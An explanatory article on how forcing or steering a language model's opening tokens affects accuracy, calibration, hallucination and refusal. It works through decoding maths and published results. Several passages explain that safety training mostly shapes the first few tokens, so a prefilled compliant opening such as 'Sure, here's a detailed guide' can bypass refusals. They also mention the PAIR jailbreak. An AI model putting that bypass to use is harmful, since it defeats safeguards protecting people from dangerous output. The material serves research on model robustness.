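# Constraining a language model's first tokens: effects on accuracy, calibration, hallucination and safety

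## How a response begins, and four ways to control it

Constraining a language model's first tokens means fixing the words that start its response, or making certain words more likely. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers constrain openings mostly for practical reasons. The software that receives the output may require valid JSON, a plain-text format for data with named fields. A researcher scoring a multiple-choice test may want only a letter, such as "C", and a company may want its chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Because every later token depends on the opening, a constraint added for format or safety can also change whether the answer is true.

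### One token at a time

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Columbia University's *Generation*, a set of lecture notes, writes the step as

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_{<t}$ is whatever output already exists, $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters, and the tilde means "draw at random from". The program draws a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws an end-of-text token or hits a length limit. This is sampling. Greedy decoding replaces the random draw with a maximum and always takes the most probable token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

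$$y_t = \arg\max_{w \in \mathcal{V}} p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a draw. Near zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding does not find the most probable response as a whole. That would take a search through $|\mathcal{V}|^T$ candidates for a response of $T$ tokens, which in practice nobody runs. A response with an unlikely first token can still be the most probable one overall, and greedy search will miss it, as Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* notes. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and publishes software for running them.)

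Suppose a user asks a model, "Is 91 a prime number?" The correct answer is no, since 7 × 13 = 91, but the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50% as the first token, "No" 30% and "Let" 20%. Greedy decoding always begins with "Yes", and sampling does so about half the time. The model then predicts how to continue a text that already contains the question and a "Yes", and most such texts go on to defend that answer. If the response begins with "Let" instead, it will likely continue with "'s check for factors", and the model may find the division by 7 before it gives an answer. The model can still write "Actually, no" after a wrong "Yes", but generation never deletes a token, so the "Yes" stays in the text and keeps affecting the probabilities of later tokens.

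Fixing the first few words of a response can have a large effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. It produced harmful output for 68.6% of them. The researchers then started each response with a refusal phrase and let the model continue, without changing its parameters. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%, and the least effective of the five phrases tested reduced it to 16.4%.

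A language model receives a chat as a single long run of tokens. A chat template converts the messages into that run, adding control tokens that mark which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. After the last user message, it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the response begins with the next token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without this marker a model may continue the user's message. The position of a phrase therefore matters as well as its wording, because the same phrase works as a request before the marker and as the model's own earlier output after it.

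Models that produce reasoning text before a final answer have two openings, one for the reasoning and one for the visible reply. According to Hugging Face, inserting text at the start of the visible reply closes the reasoning block before generation begins, so the model can't use the block to work out its answer. Inserting text at the start of the reasoning leaves the block open.

### Four methods of control

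The simplest method is to ask for the opening in the prompt, for example by adding "Answer only with yes or no." This makes a compliant opening more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Structured outputs*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, lists invalid JSON, missing fields and values of the wrong type as errors that can still occur after careful prompting.

In prefilling, the developer writes the first tokens of the response and the model continues from there. The shortest example in an older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, is a single opening brace, `{`, which makes the model skip its preamble and go straight to the JSON object. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefills, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

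A prefill fixes only its own tokens. The tokens after it still depend on the model's probabilities, and models differ a good deal in how closely they follow the prefill. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, started responses with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and checked whether the most probable next token was a valid option letter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the prefill raised the share of questions where it was from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Phi-4-14B the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so on most questions the most probable token was still not a valid letter.

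Constrained decoding changes the model's token probabilities directly. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and value types that the output must contain. For the prime-number question, it might specify a JSON object with one field, `is_prime`, whose value must be true or false. At every step, the decoding software blocks each token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Where the schema allows only one continuation, as in the middle of a field name, the model has no influence on the output. At the value, the model's probabilities determine whether true or false appears. The model cannot write "Let's check for factors" because the schema has no field for it.

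Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, left out the combination of a grammar constraint and a prompt that doesn't mention the format, because it produced incoherent text. Most real systems that use constrained decoding therefore also ask for the format in the prompt, and an experiment has to be designed to separate the effects of the two.

The last method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, in this case responses that share an opening. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained reasoning models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" whenever the prompt was harmful. They trained only on the eight tokens of that phrase, not on the reasoning after it. Training makes the opening more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the phrase can also appear on harmless prompts or several times in one response.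 In the 8-billion-parameter model, it appeared 0.22 times per response on competition mathematics, 1.71 times on plainly harmful requests, and more than eight times under PAIR, an automated attack that rewords harmful requests until one succeeds. Jeung and colleagues also tested a version without training, in which they prefilled the same eight tokens on every prompt, including harmless ones.

Ordinary safety training also teaches a model how to begin its responses, intentionally or not. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of the model above, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. They also found that safety training had changed the model's probabilities mostly over the first few tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this as a known property of current models and bases a defence on it. A refusal that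 depends on a likely opening is fragile, because a prefill can replace that opening and repeated sampling can occasionally produce a different one.

Some research on "prefixes" concerns text in the input rather than the start of the response. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) fine-tuned models on data containing phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation". The paper's formula puts the phrase before the task prompt, so the results bear only indirectly on trained openings.

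### Three kinds of opening

How a developer imposes an opening matters less, for many purposes, than what the opening already settles.

Some openings, such as "The correct option is:", contain no answer and favour no option, but they make the next token the answer. The evaluation software described in lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat templates* lets researchers insert a similar one, "The answer is: ". On the prime-number question, this opening almost rules out the path that starts with checking for factors. It brings forward the commitment, the step at which the choice of token settles the response's answer.

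Other openings, such as "Let's think about safety first", steer the response without ruling out any answer. They change what the model writes before it answers, which makes some answers more likely and others less. Attackers use "Sure, here's a detailed guide" to steer the model the opposite way, toward complying with harmful requests.

Some openings fix the answer itself. Once a response to the prime-number question begins with "Yes", the model can only elaborate or contradict itself. In an example from Anthropic's older guide, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill ends "it would be green because", leaving only the reasons to generate. This is harmless for a colour, but with a date or a drug dose, the same construction would produce reasons for whatever answer the developer, or an unlucky first token, had put there.

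The kind of effect depends on the question as well as the opening words. "Yes" in reply to "Can you help with my essay?" determines almost nothing about the rest of the response. "I cannot" sets the direction of the response to most requests, but it is nearly the whole answer to a harmful one. A schema can produce any of the three effects, depending on whether its first field contains reasoning, contains the answer, or allows only one value.

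The first token of a response is also easy to confuse with the first answer token, where the answer itself begins. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C". A scorer who looks only at the first token records the answer as "A", which here is just an English article.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Changes in accuracy are best given in percentage points (the difference between two percentages), which are easy to confuse with relative changes. When Lee and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B for JSON without enforcing it, accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 84.4% to 77.6%, a drop of 6.8 percentage points, or about 8% of the original score.

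Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The confidence may be a number the model states in words or a probability that researchers read off its tokens. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

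$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. An invented example with 100 answers and three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 10 (50%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |

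The calibration error is 12.5 points, usually written 0.125, and overall accuracy is 68%. If the model had given each of these answers 68% confidence, its calibration error would be zero but its accuracy would be the same, so a constraint can change either measure without changing the other. Calibration error also depends somewhat on where the bins are divided. Cappelletti and colleagues therefore also report adaptive calibration error, which uses bins that each hold about the same number of predictions.

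A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain one. Some studies count every wrong answer as a hallucination, and some divide by the number of questions the model attempted instead of by all questions. The choice of denominator matters because attempted questions exclude abstentions, which are replies that give no answer because the model lacks the knowledge.

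Two rates measure safety, each on different prompts. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that get harmful output. Qi and colleagues had another model, GPT-4, judge each response, and they call this rate the attack success rate when someone is deliberately attacking the model. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones.

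Under these definitions, a single intervention can improve one measure while worsening another. A model that began every response with "I cannot" and stopped there would have a harmful-response rate of zero and a false-refusal rate of 100%. Forcing a model to answer factual questions can create a similar trade-off. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. A schema that allows no abstention makes it guess on those 30, and 10 of the guesses are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the hallucination rate, counting wrong answers over all questions, triples from 10% to 30%.

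The effect of a trained safety opening on accuracy may depend on the model and the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model of Jeung and colleagues, the opening cut the harmfulness score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 37.3 to 0.0. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 84.0% on MATH500, the competition mathematics test, but rose from 44.4% to 48.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model with the same opening lost only 0.4 points on MATH500.

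## What probability theory says about forced openings

Prefilling leaves the model's own distribution over continuations intact, but constrained decoding rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens, which can favour one answer over another for reasons unrelated to the question.

### Prefilling is conditioning

The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities:

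$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Suppose a developer fixes the first few tokens to be the string $a$. The model draws each remaining token given the prompt, $a$ and whatever it has written since. Multiplying those probabilities gives

$$p(\text{rest} \mid x, a) = \frac{p(a, \text{rest} \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

which is the definition of a conditional probability. A prefilled response therefore has the same distribution as a response that the developer gets by sampling without a prefill, again and again, until one happens to begin with $a$. In the prime-number example "Let" had a probability of 20% as the first token. A developer could draw about five responses, on average, to get one that starts with "Let", or prefill the word and get an equivalent sample straight away.

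The formula still holds when $a$ is very unlikely, say one in a million, but it guarantees only that the continuation follows the model's conditional probabilities, which may then be poor. The training text will contain almost no examples of this prompt followed by this opening, so the model has to extrapolate from other contexts where similar words appeared. This is an argument about training, not a theorem, but it would help explain why a prefill can get past safety training, which mostly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens.

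### Masking and rescaling

In constrained decoding, a program called an incremental parser reads the partial output and returns the set of tokens that can legally come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure and notes that it works with greedy decoding as well as with sampling. Write $s$ for the answer, $r$ for any reasoning text before it, and $V_C(s_{<t})$ for the set of legal tokens at step $t$. The decoder first adds up the probability that the model gives to legal tokens:

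$$Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_C(s_{<t})} p(v \mid x, r, s_{<t})$$

It then sets every other token to zero and divides the legal ones by $Z_t$, so that they sum to 1 again. If the mask removes 20% of the probability, $Z_t$ is 0.8 and each surviving token becomes 25% more likely. Over a complete legal answer the divisions multiply:

$$p_C(s \mid x, r) = \frac{p(s \mid x, r)}{\prod_{t} Z_t}$$

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, turned this formula into a guarantee. They hold the prompt and the reasoning text fixed, take the correct answer to be one particular token sequence $Y^*$, and assume that the constraint permits it. Then

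$$p_C(Y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{p(Y^* \mid x, r)}{\prod_{t} Z_t^*} \;\ge\; p(Y^* \mid x, r)$$

where $Z_t^*$ is the legal probability at each step along the correct answer. Every $Z_t^*$ is at most 1, so the product is too, and dividing by it can't make the correct answer less likely. If the mask removes any token with positive probability along that path, the correct answer becomes strictly more likely. For instance, suppose the model writes the correct answer half the time, and the mask removes 20% of the probability at one step of it and 10% at another. The product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability of a correct answer rises from 50% to about 69%.

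That result concerns sampling. Greedy decoding needs a separate argument, and Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their experiments greedily. Suppose the model's greedy output is correct and legal. Its first token was the most probable in the whole vocabulary. The mask keeps that token and divides the probabilities of all the remaining tokens by the same number, so it is still the most probable. The same holds at every later step, because the preceding text is unchanged. Masking can therefore change a greedy output only if the output contains an illegal token. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds this property into its definition of sound constrained decoding, which requires a legal unconstrained output to stay exactly as it was.

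The assumption that the constraint permits the correct answer can easily fail. Nguyen and colleagues found models that wrapped correct JSON in a Markdown code fence, which starts with a row of backticks. Many applications would accept that output, but a strict JSON schema blocks the first backtick. Suppose a model gives the right answer inside a fence 60% of the time, the right answer as bare JSON 10% of the time, and a wrong answer as bare JSON 30% of the time. A grader that accepts both forms would score it at 70%. Blocking the fence leaves only the 40% of probability on bare JSON, so accuracy falls to 10/40, or 25%. The theorem holds only if the grader also rejects fenced answers, in which case the constraint raises accuracy from 10% to 25%.

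### Why masking falls short of the ideal

The theorem compares masking with no constraint. A more demanding comparison is with exact conditioning, which means sampling from the model's own distribution over complete responses, restricted to those that satisfy the constraint. Prefilling an opening achieves this, but masking usually doesn't when the constraint applies to later tokens.

Suppose a model's first token is a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4, and the schema permits both. The model completes a response that fits the schema only 10% of the time after a, but 90% of the time after b. Suppose also that the correct response is the one that starts with b and fits the schema.

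Without a constraint, 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the model's responses are legal and start with *a*, 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% are legal and start with *b*, and the other 58% are illegal. Exact conditioning discards the illegal responses and keeps the proportions among the rest, so 0.36/0.42, or about 86%, start with *b*. Masking removes illegal tokens one step at a time. No token is illegal at the first step, so $Z_1$ is 1 and the model still samples *a* 60% of the time. The mask then forces a legal continuation after either token.

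| Method | Legal, starts with a | Legal, starts with b | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Token-by-token masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Exact conditioning | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Consistent with the theorem, masking doesn't lower the probability of the correct response, b, which rises from 36% to 40%. But the probability of the wrong legal response rises from 6% to 60%. Before masking, b was six times as likely as the wrong legal response, and now it is less likely. Dividing by $\prod_t Z_t$ boosts a response most where the mask removes the most probability, so the biggest gains go to responses that the model was least likely to finish legally. Greedy decoding does even worse in this example because it always starts with a and never reaches b.

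Rejection sampling is a simple way to get the 86%. A program draws complete responses without a constraint and discards illegal ones until a legal one appears. With 42% of responses legal, that takes 2.4 draws on average. The method becomes impractical when legal responses are rare, which is often why a developer wanted constrained decoding.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named the task of sampling from the exact distribution without this waste. They showed that the decoder is missing one quantity, the probability that the model will finish legally if it takes a given token. They call it expected future grammaticality and write it $c$. The exact probability of a next token is proportional to

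$$p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \cdot c(s_{\le t})$$

In the example, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for b, so b's probability is again 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%. Ordinary masking amounts to setting $c$ to 1 for every token that has any legal continuation, however improbable.

Park and colleagues used a grammar that permits the string 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings beginning with 1. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time when unconstrained. Under masking, only 30% of its outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and after a 0 the only legal output was 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an idealised version in which the model picks each digit by a fair coin toss. Each of the 17 legal strings should then have a probability of 1/17,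 but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The gap between masking and exact conditioning depends on how much $c$ varies between legal tokens. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two agree at a given step if and only if $c$ is the same for every legal token. Prefilling is therefore exact, because each forced position has only one legal token and every token is legal afterwards. The paper also measured the gap for Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 legal strings. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, compared with 0.46 in the a/b example. On strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, though in that test the model produced a legal string only about once in ten million attempts without constraints.

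### Attempts to close the gap

Nie and colleagues also proved that computing $c$ exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of search problems. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this, so practical methods estimate $c$.

ASAp, the method of Park and colleagues, estimates $c$ from its own samples. It starts with $c = 1$ everywhere, which is ordinary masking. After each output, it adds up the probability that the mask removed at each token and lowers its estimates to match. In the a/b example, if the first sample starts with a, 90% of the continuations turn out to be illegal, so ASAp sets $c(a)$ to 0.1. On the next draw, a has a weight of 0.06 and b still has 0.4, so b has an 87% chance of being chosen. Once b has been sampled too, $c(b)$ falls to 0.9 and the probability of b settles at 86%. Park and colleagues proved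 that the estimates always converge to the true values, but convergence can be very slow when there are many possible paths.

Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from the model Mistral-7B. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced only 12. On another, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69, while masking, which happened to be biased toward the most likely output, produced 363. Even if ASAp converged perfectly, it would only reproduce the model's relative probabilities for legal outputs, so it improves accuracy only if those probabilities favor correct outputs.

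ASAp is also slow. Özgü and colleagues compared the methods on 14 grammars for small logic expressions, capping ASAp at 100 samples per grammar. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking, and was further from the exact distribution than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. On a full grammar for database queries, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output. Their own method, SHIM, does this work before deployment. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record which ones end up legal, and train a small model to predict legality from the parser's current state and the candidate next token. They use the prediction as an estimate of $c$. The simpler of the two versions with access to the parser's state took 2.5 seconds per output and matched or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars.

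*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly alters a legal output and accepts or rejects each change. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports outputs closer to the model's distribution than masking or ASAp produced on four datasets. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to fit the grammar without changing the decoder, which improved constrained greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks. It is less clear how much these methods matter for ordinary JSON, because Lee and colleagues traced most of the accuracy loss there to the prompt and a smaller part to the decoder.

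### When the schema forbids "I don't know"

Even exact conditioning gives a misleading result if the constraint removes something the user needed. Suppose a user asks in which city a minor French painter died, and the right answer is Paris. For simplicity, each possible answer is a single token. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, "Lyon" 0.15 and "I don't know" 0.60. The schema requires a city, so the mask removes "I don't know". $Z_1$ is 0.40, so "Paris" rises to 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and "Lyon" to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375.

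The constraint raises the share of right answers from 25% to 62.5%, as the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues predicts, but it also raises the share of wrong answers from 15% to 37.5%. The model is no better at telling Paris from Lyon, since 25 of every 40 responses that name a city are right both with and without the constraint. Grammar-aligned decoding would give the same result, because both remaining answers are complete after one token. Neither can become invalid later, so masking already gives the model's exact distribution conditional on the constraint.

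Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Nguyen and colleagues score an answer as 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so an abstention scores the same as an error. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. The expected score is then $0.25 - 0.15k$ without the constraint and $0.625 - 0.375k$ with it, which is 2.5 times as much. Both scores are zero when $k = 5/3$, so the constraint raises the score if the penalty is smaller than that and lowers it if the penalty is larger. For example, the constraint raises the score from 0.10 to 0.25 when the penalty is 1 point, and lowers it from −0.20 to −0.50 when the penalty is 3.

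The constraint also raises the model's apparent confidence. A program that reads the probability of "Paris" from the constrained output finds 62.5%, up from 25% without the constraint. Greedy decoding hides the change even more, because it outputs "Paris" every time instead of "I don't know". The constrained probability may still be well calibrated, if the model is right on about 62.5% of such questions when it has to name a city, but the rescaling doesn't ensure that. It also discards the 60% that the model had put on not knowing. The decoder computes that figure, as $1 - Z_1$, and a developer could store it next to the answer as a warning. Required fields in real schemas pose the same problem when the source text has no value for them.

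### When the constraint removes the reasoning

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues holds the reasoning text fixed, and many constraints don't. The overall chance of a correct answer averages over all the reasoning texts that the model might write:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(Y^* \mid x, r)$$

The theorem covers the second factor. A mask applied only after the reasoning can raise the second factor without changing the first. A schema applied from the first token changes the first factor, because it changes which reasoning texts are possible.

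Suppose half of a model's responses work through the problem before answering and are right 90% of the time, while the other half answer immediately and are right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 65%. A schema with a single answer field makes the model always answer immediately. Even if masking raises the accuracy of immediate answers from 40% to 45% by preventing malformed ones, overall accuracy falls by 20 points. The theorem still holds for each response taken separately.

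Nguyen and colleagues analyze this situation separately. Accuracy is zero if a constraint excludes every reasoning text that leads to the correct answer, and perfect if it permits only those texts and the correct answer. Real constraints remove some good reasoning and some bad, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their effect on accuracy is "indeterminate in general".

Banerjee and colleagues prove more about grammars that allow only a finite list of answers, such as a schema that permits only yes or no. Their proof uses a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about how much a language model can compute while producing one token. A model has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through them once. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this computation can be reproduced by a circuit of threshold gates, each of which compares the number of its inputs that are 1 with a fixed number.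 The circuit gets wider as the prompt gets longer, but its depth, the number of gates that must act one after another, stays constant.

The proof then takes only a few steps:

1. The list of answers is finite, so no answer is longer than some fixed number of tokens, $N$.
2. A circuit of constant depth $D$ can compute each token. The mask only multiplies the result by zeros and ones, so the depth remains constant.
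3. Stacking $N$ such circuits gives a circuit of depth $N \times D$, which doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

The constrained model can therefore solve only problems in the class $TC^0$, those that threshold circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve. Complexity theorists widely believe that this class excludes the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Finding the answer seems to require following links one after another, and the number of links grows with the network. If this belief is correct, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every network when the grammar permits only yes or no.

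Reasoning text removes the limit because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. Banerjee and colleagues proved that if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, for any step-by-step computation there is a model that can carry it out, using about one token per step. Their decoding method, also called CRANE, applies the idea to existing models. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`, the decoder enforces the grammar until the closing marker, and then the model writes freely again.

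The limit comes from having so few tokens before the answer, so other methods of control can impose it too. A model that obeys the instruction "Answer only with yes or no" has just as few. The prefill "The correct option is:" has a similar effect because it adds only a few fixed tokens before the answer, and any explanation the model writes afterward can't change that answer.

The result is about worst cases as problems grow, so it does not rule out a correct one-token answer for a network of ten points. It doesn't apply to a schema with a free-text field before the answer, because the set of legal outputs is then infinite and the model can reason in that field. It also gives no reason to expect harm on a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which requires only retrieving one fact. If early commitment damages factual recall, there must be another explanation, such as how the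 model's probabilities over possible answers change before it commits to one.

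## Measurements of the model's probabilities when it commits to an answer

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, researchers can check how much probability it assigned to the right answer when the wrong one began. If the right answer had almost none, the model probably lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it. If the right answer was a close second, a small change to the opening of the response might have changed the result.

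### How much probability the right answer had

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities of 18 Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, when they committed to an answer. Nine were base models and nine were instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow users' requests.

Many answers have several acceptable forms that start with different tokens, so the researchers added them up. For each question they took the accepted names from the dataset (typically 5 to 20), varied the capital letters and the leading space, and collected the first token of every version in a set $S$. The probability mass on the right answer is

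$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $t$ is the step of the first answer token. In one example the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24.4%, "C" 13.1% and "St" 11.5%, and with small amounts on other forms the right answer had 50.1% in total. But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 31.2%, which starts a different answer. Greedy decoding compares tokens, not answers, so it chose "Mos".

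Each model answered 3,000 trivia questions with greedy decoding. Yeom and colleagues called a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the share of wrong answers that were commitment failures rose from 16% at 0.8 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, it rose from 16% at 1 billion to 47% at 70 billion, both because commitment failures increased from 401 to 780 and because other errors fell from 2,158 to 879.

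In about 20% of commitment failures, the first token didn't fit the right answer. In the rest, the first token fit but a later one didn't, as when the model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". These later errors are weak evidence that the model had the right answer available, since "Adam" counts toward Adam Smith even if the model gave it a high probability only because of Adam Levine. Failures with a wrong first token are clearer evidence, but they make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. Even in those, some of the probability on a token like "Saint" may come from other saints' names.

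Some of the later divergences could also be right answers in a form that the dataset doesn't list, because the researchers marked a short answer wrong if it failed a substring match against the accepted names. In the two largest tuned models, 77% and 83% of the later divergences agreed with an accepted name for at least two tokens. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington", but searching the response for the accepted name would mark that answer correct.

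Splits like the one in the Saint Basil's example explain few errors. Yeom and colleagues tried a decoder that picks the answer with the most combined probability instead of the single most probable token. It corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of the wrong first tokens in the two largest base models, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in their tuned versions. In the tuned 72-billion-parameter model, one form typically held nearly all of the right answer's probability, but the right answer still came second because the wrong token had about 1.65 times as much.

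This also weakens the paper's main comparison. The researchers only required correct and wrong answers to have a mass of at least 0.2, though the abstract describes the two groups as having matched support and differing in how the probability is spread. In the tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mass averaged about 0.79 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong first tokens.

The 0.2 threshold is arbitrary, and it allows up to 80% of the probability to lie elsewhere. The rise with size appears at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, but the models differ in more than size. The four smaller Qwen models are from a newer generation than the largest one. According to the main text, the researchers also compressed those four to 4-bit numbers, which can degrade a model, though an appendix lists them at 16-bit precision. The results for full-sentence answers also conflict, because the right answer's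 average probability mass in wrong responses is 0.77 in the main text and close to zero in an appendix.

### Raising the right answer's score

A probability shows that the right answer lost, but not what would have made it win. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for that in the model's internal states. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. After the last layer, it compares this list, $h$, with a stored direction $w_v$ for each token $v$. The result is a score, $z_v = \langle h, w_v \rangle$, and a higher score means a higher probability. The margin is the score of the right first token $a$ minus that of its strongest rival $b$:

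$$M = z_a - z_b$$

Ruscio and Thompson ran two tests, which they call read and write. In the read test, they decode the model's middle layers and check whether the right token already beats up to eight decoys, which are the first tokens of other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. In the write test, they check whether the right token has the highest final score among tokens that contain a letter or digit, or equivalently, whether the margin is positive.

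Eight models each answered 500 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Of the questions that failed the write test, 23% to 43% passed the read test, depending on the model and which of three decoding methods was used. With a control decoder trained on random labels, 10% to 15% passed, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. Only 10% to 16% of failures passed under all three methods. The right answer therefore does seem to be present inside the model in some failures, but it is hard to tell which ones.

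The researchers then edited the final state to strengthen the right answer. In the earlier example of the French painter, suppose "Paris" scores 11 and "Lyon" 13, a margin of −2. The edit moves $h$ along the direction for "Paris" until its support reaches the median level in the model's correct answers. If this raises "Paris" to 15, and "Lyon" rises to 13.5 because the two directions overlap, the margin becomes +1.5 and the model writes "Paris".

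| Models | Right first token after the edit | Right full answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 82.7–92.5% of failures | 30.5–38.0% of failures |
| Five Qwen3 base models, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 47.0–85.4% of failures | 20.7–37.1% of failures |

A random edit of the same size recovered at most 0.6% of first tokens in the eight models. Weakening the rival instead, to the level typical of rivals in correct answers, recovered 2.6% to 7.6%. Only two of the eight models are instruction-tuned, and the Qwen3 models are all base models, so the results provide little evidence about the chat models that most people use.

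The edit needs the right answer as an input, so it can't correct errors in practice. It also doesn't show why the errors happened, because raising a token's score to a winning level usually makes the model output it, whether or not the model had any evidence for it. Ruscio and Thompson paired failures that had passed the read test with failures that had not passed but had a similar margin. The edit corrected the first group less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

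A second experiment comes closer to identifying a cause. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another, such as "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". They found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. Three quarters of the way through the layers, they copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one and let the model finish. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while a state copied from a different question did so in at most 12%. The model could retrieve these facts, and the text around the question determined whether it did. A forced opening also changes the text just before the answer, so it could help or hurt recall in the same way. However, the experiment covers only questions that the model answers correctly in some format, and the copied state may already contain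 the answer by that layer.

Common words may also have an advantage. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token, and the tokens it favoured tended to be frequent. But removing the direction linked to frequency recovered at most 5.4% of the right first tokens, so this bias is not the main cause of the failures.

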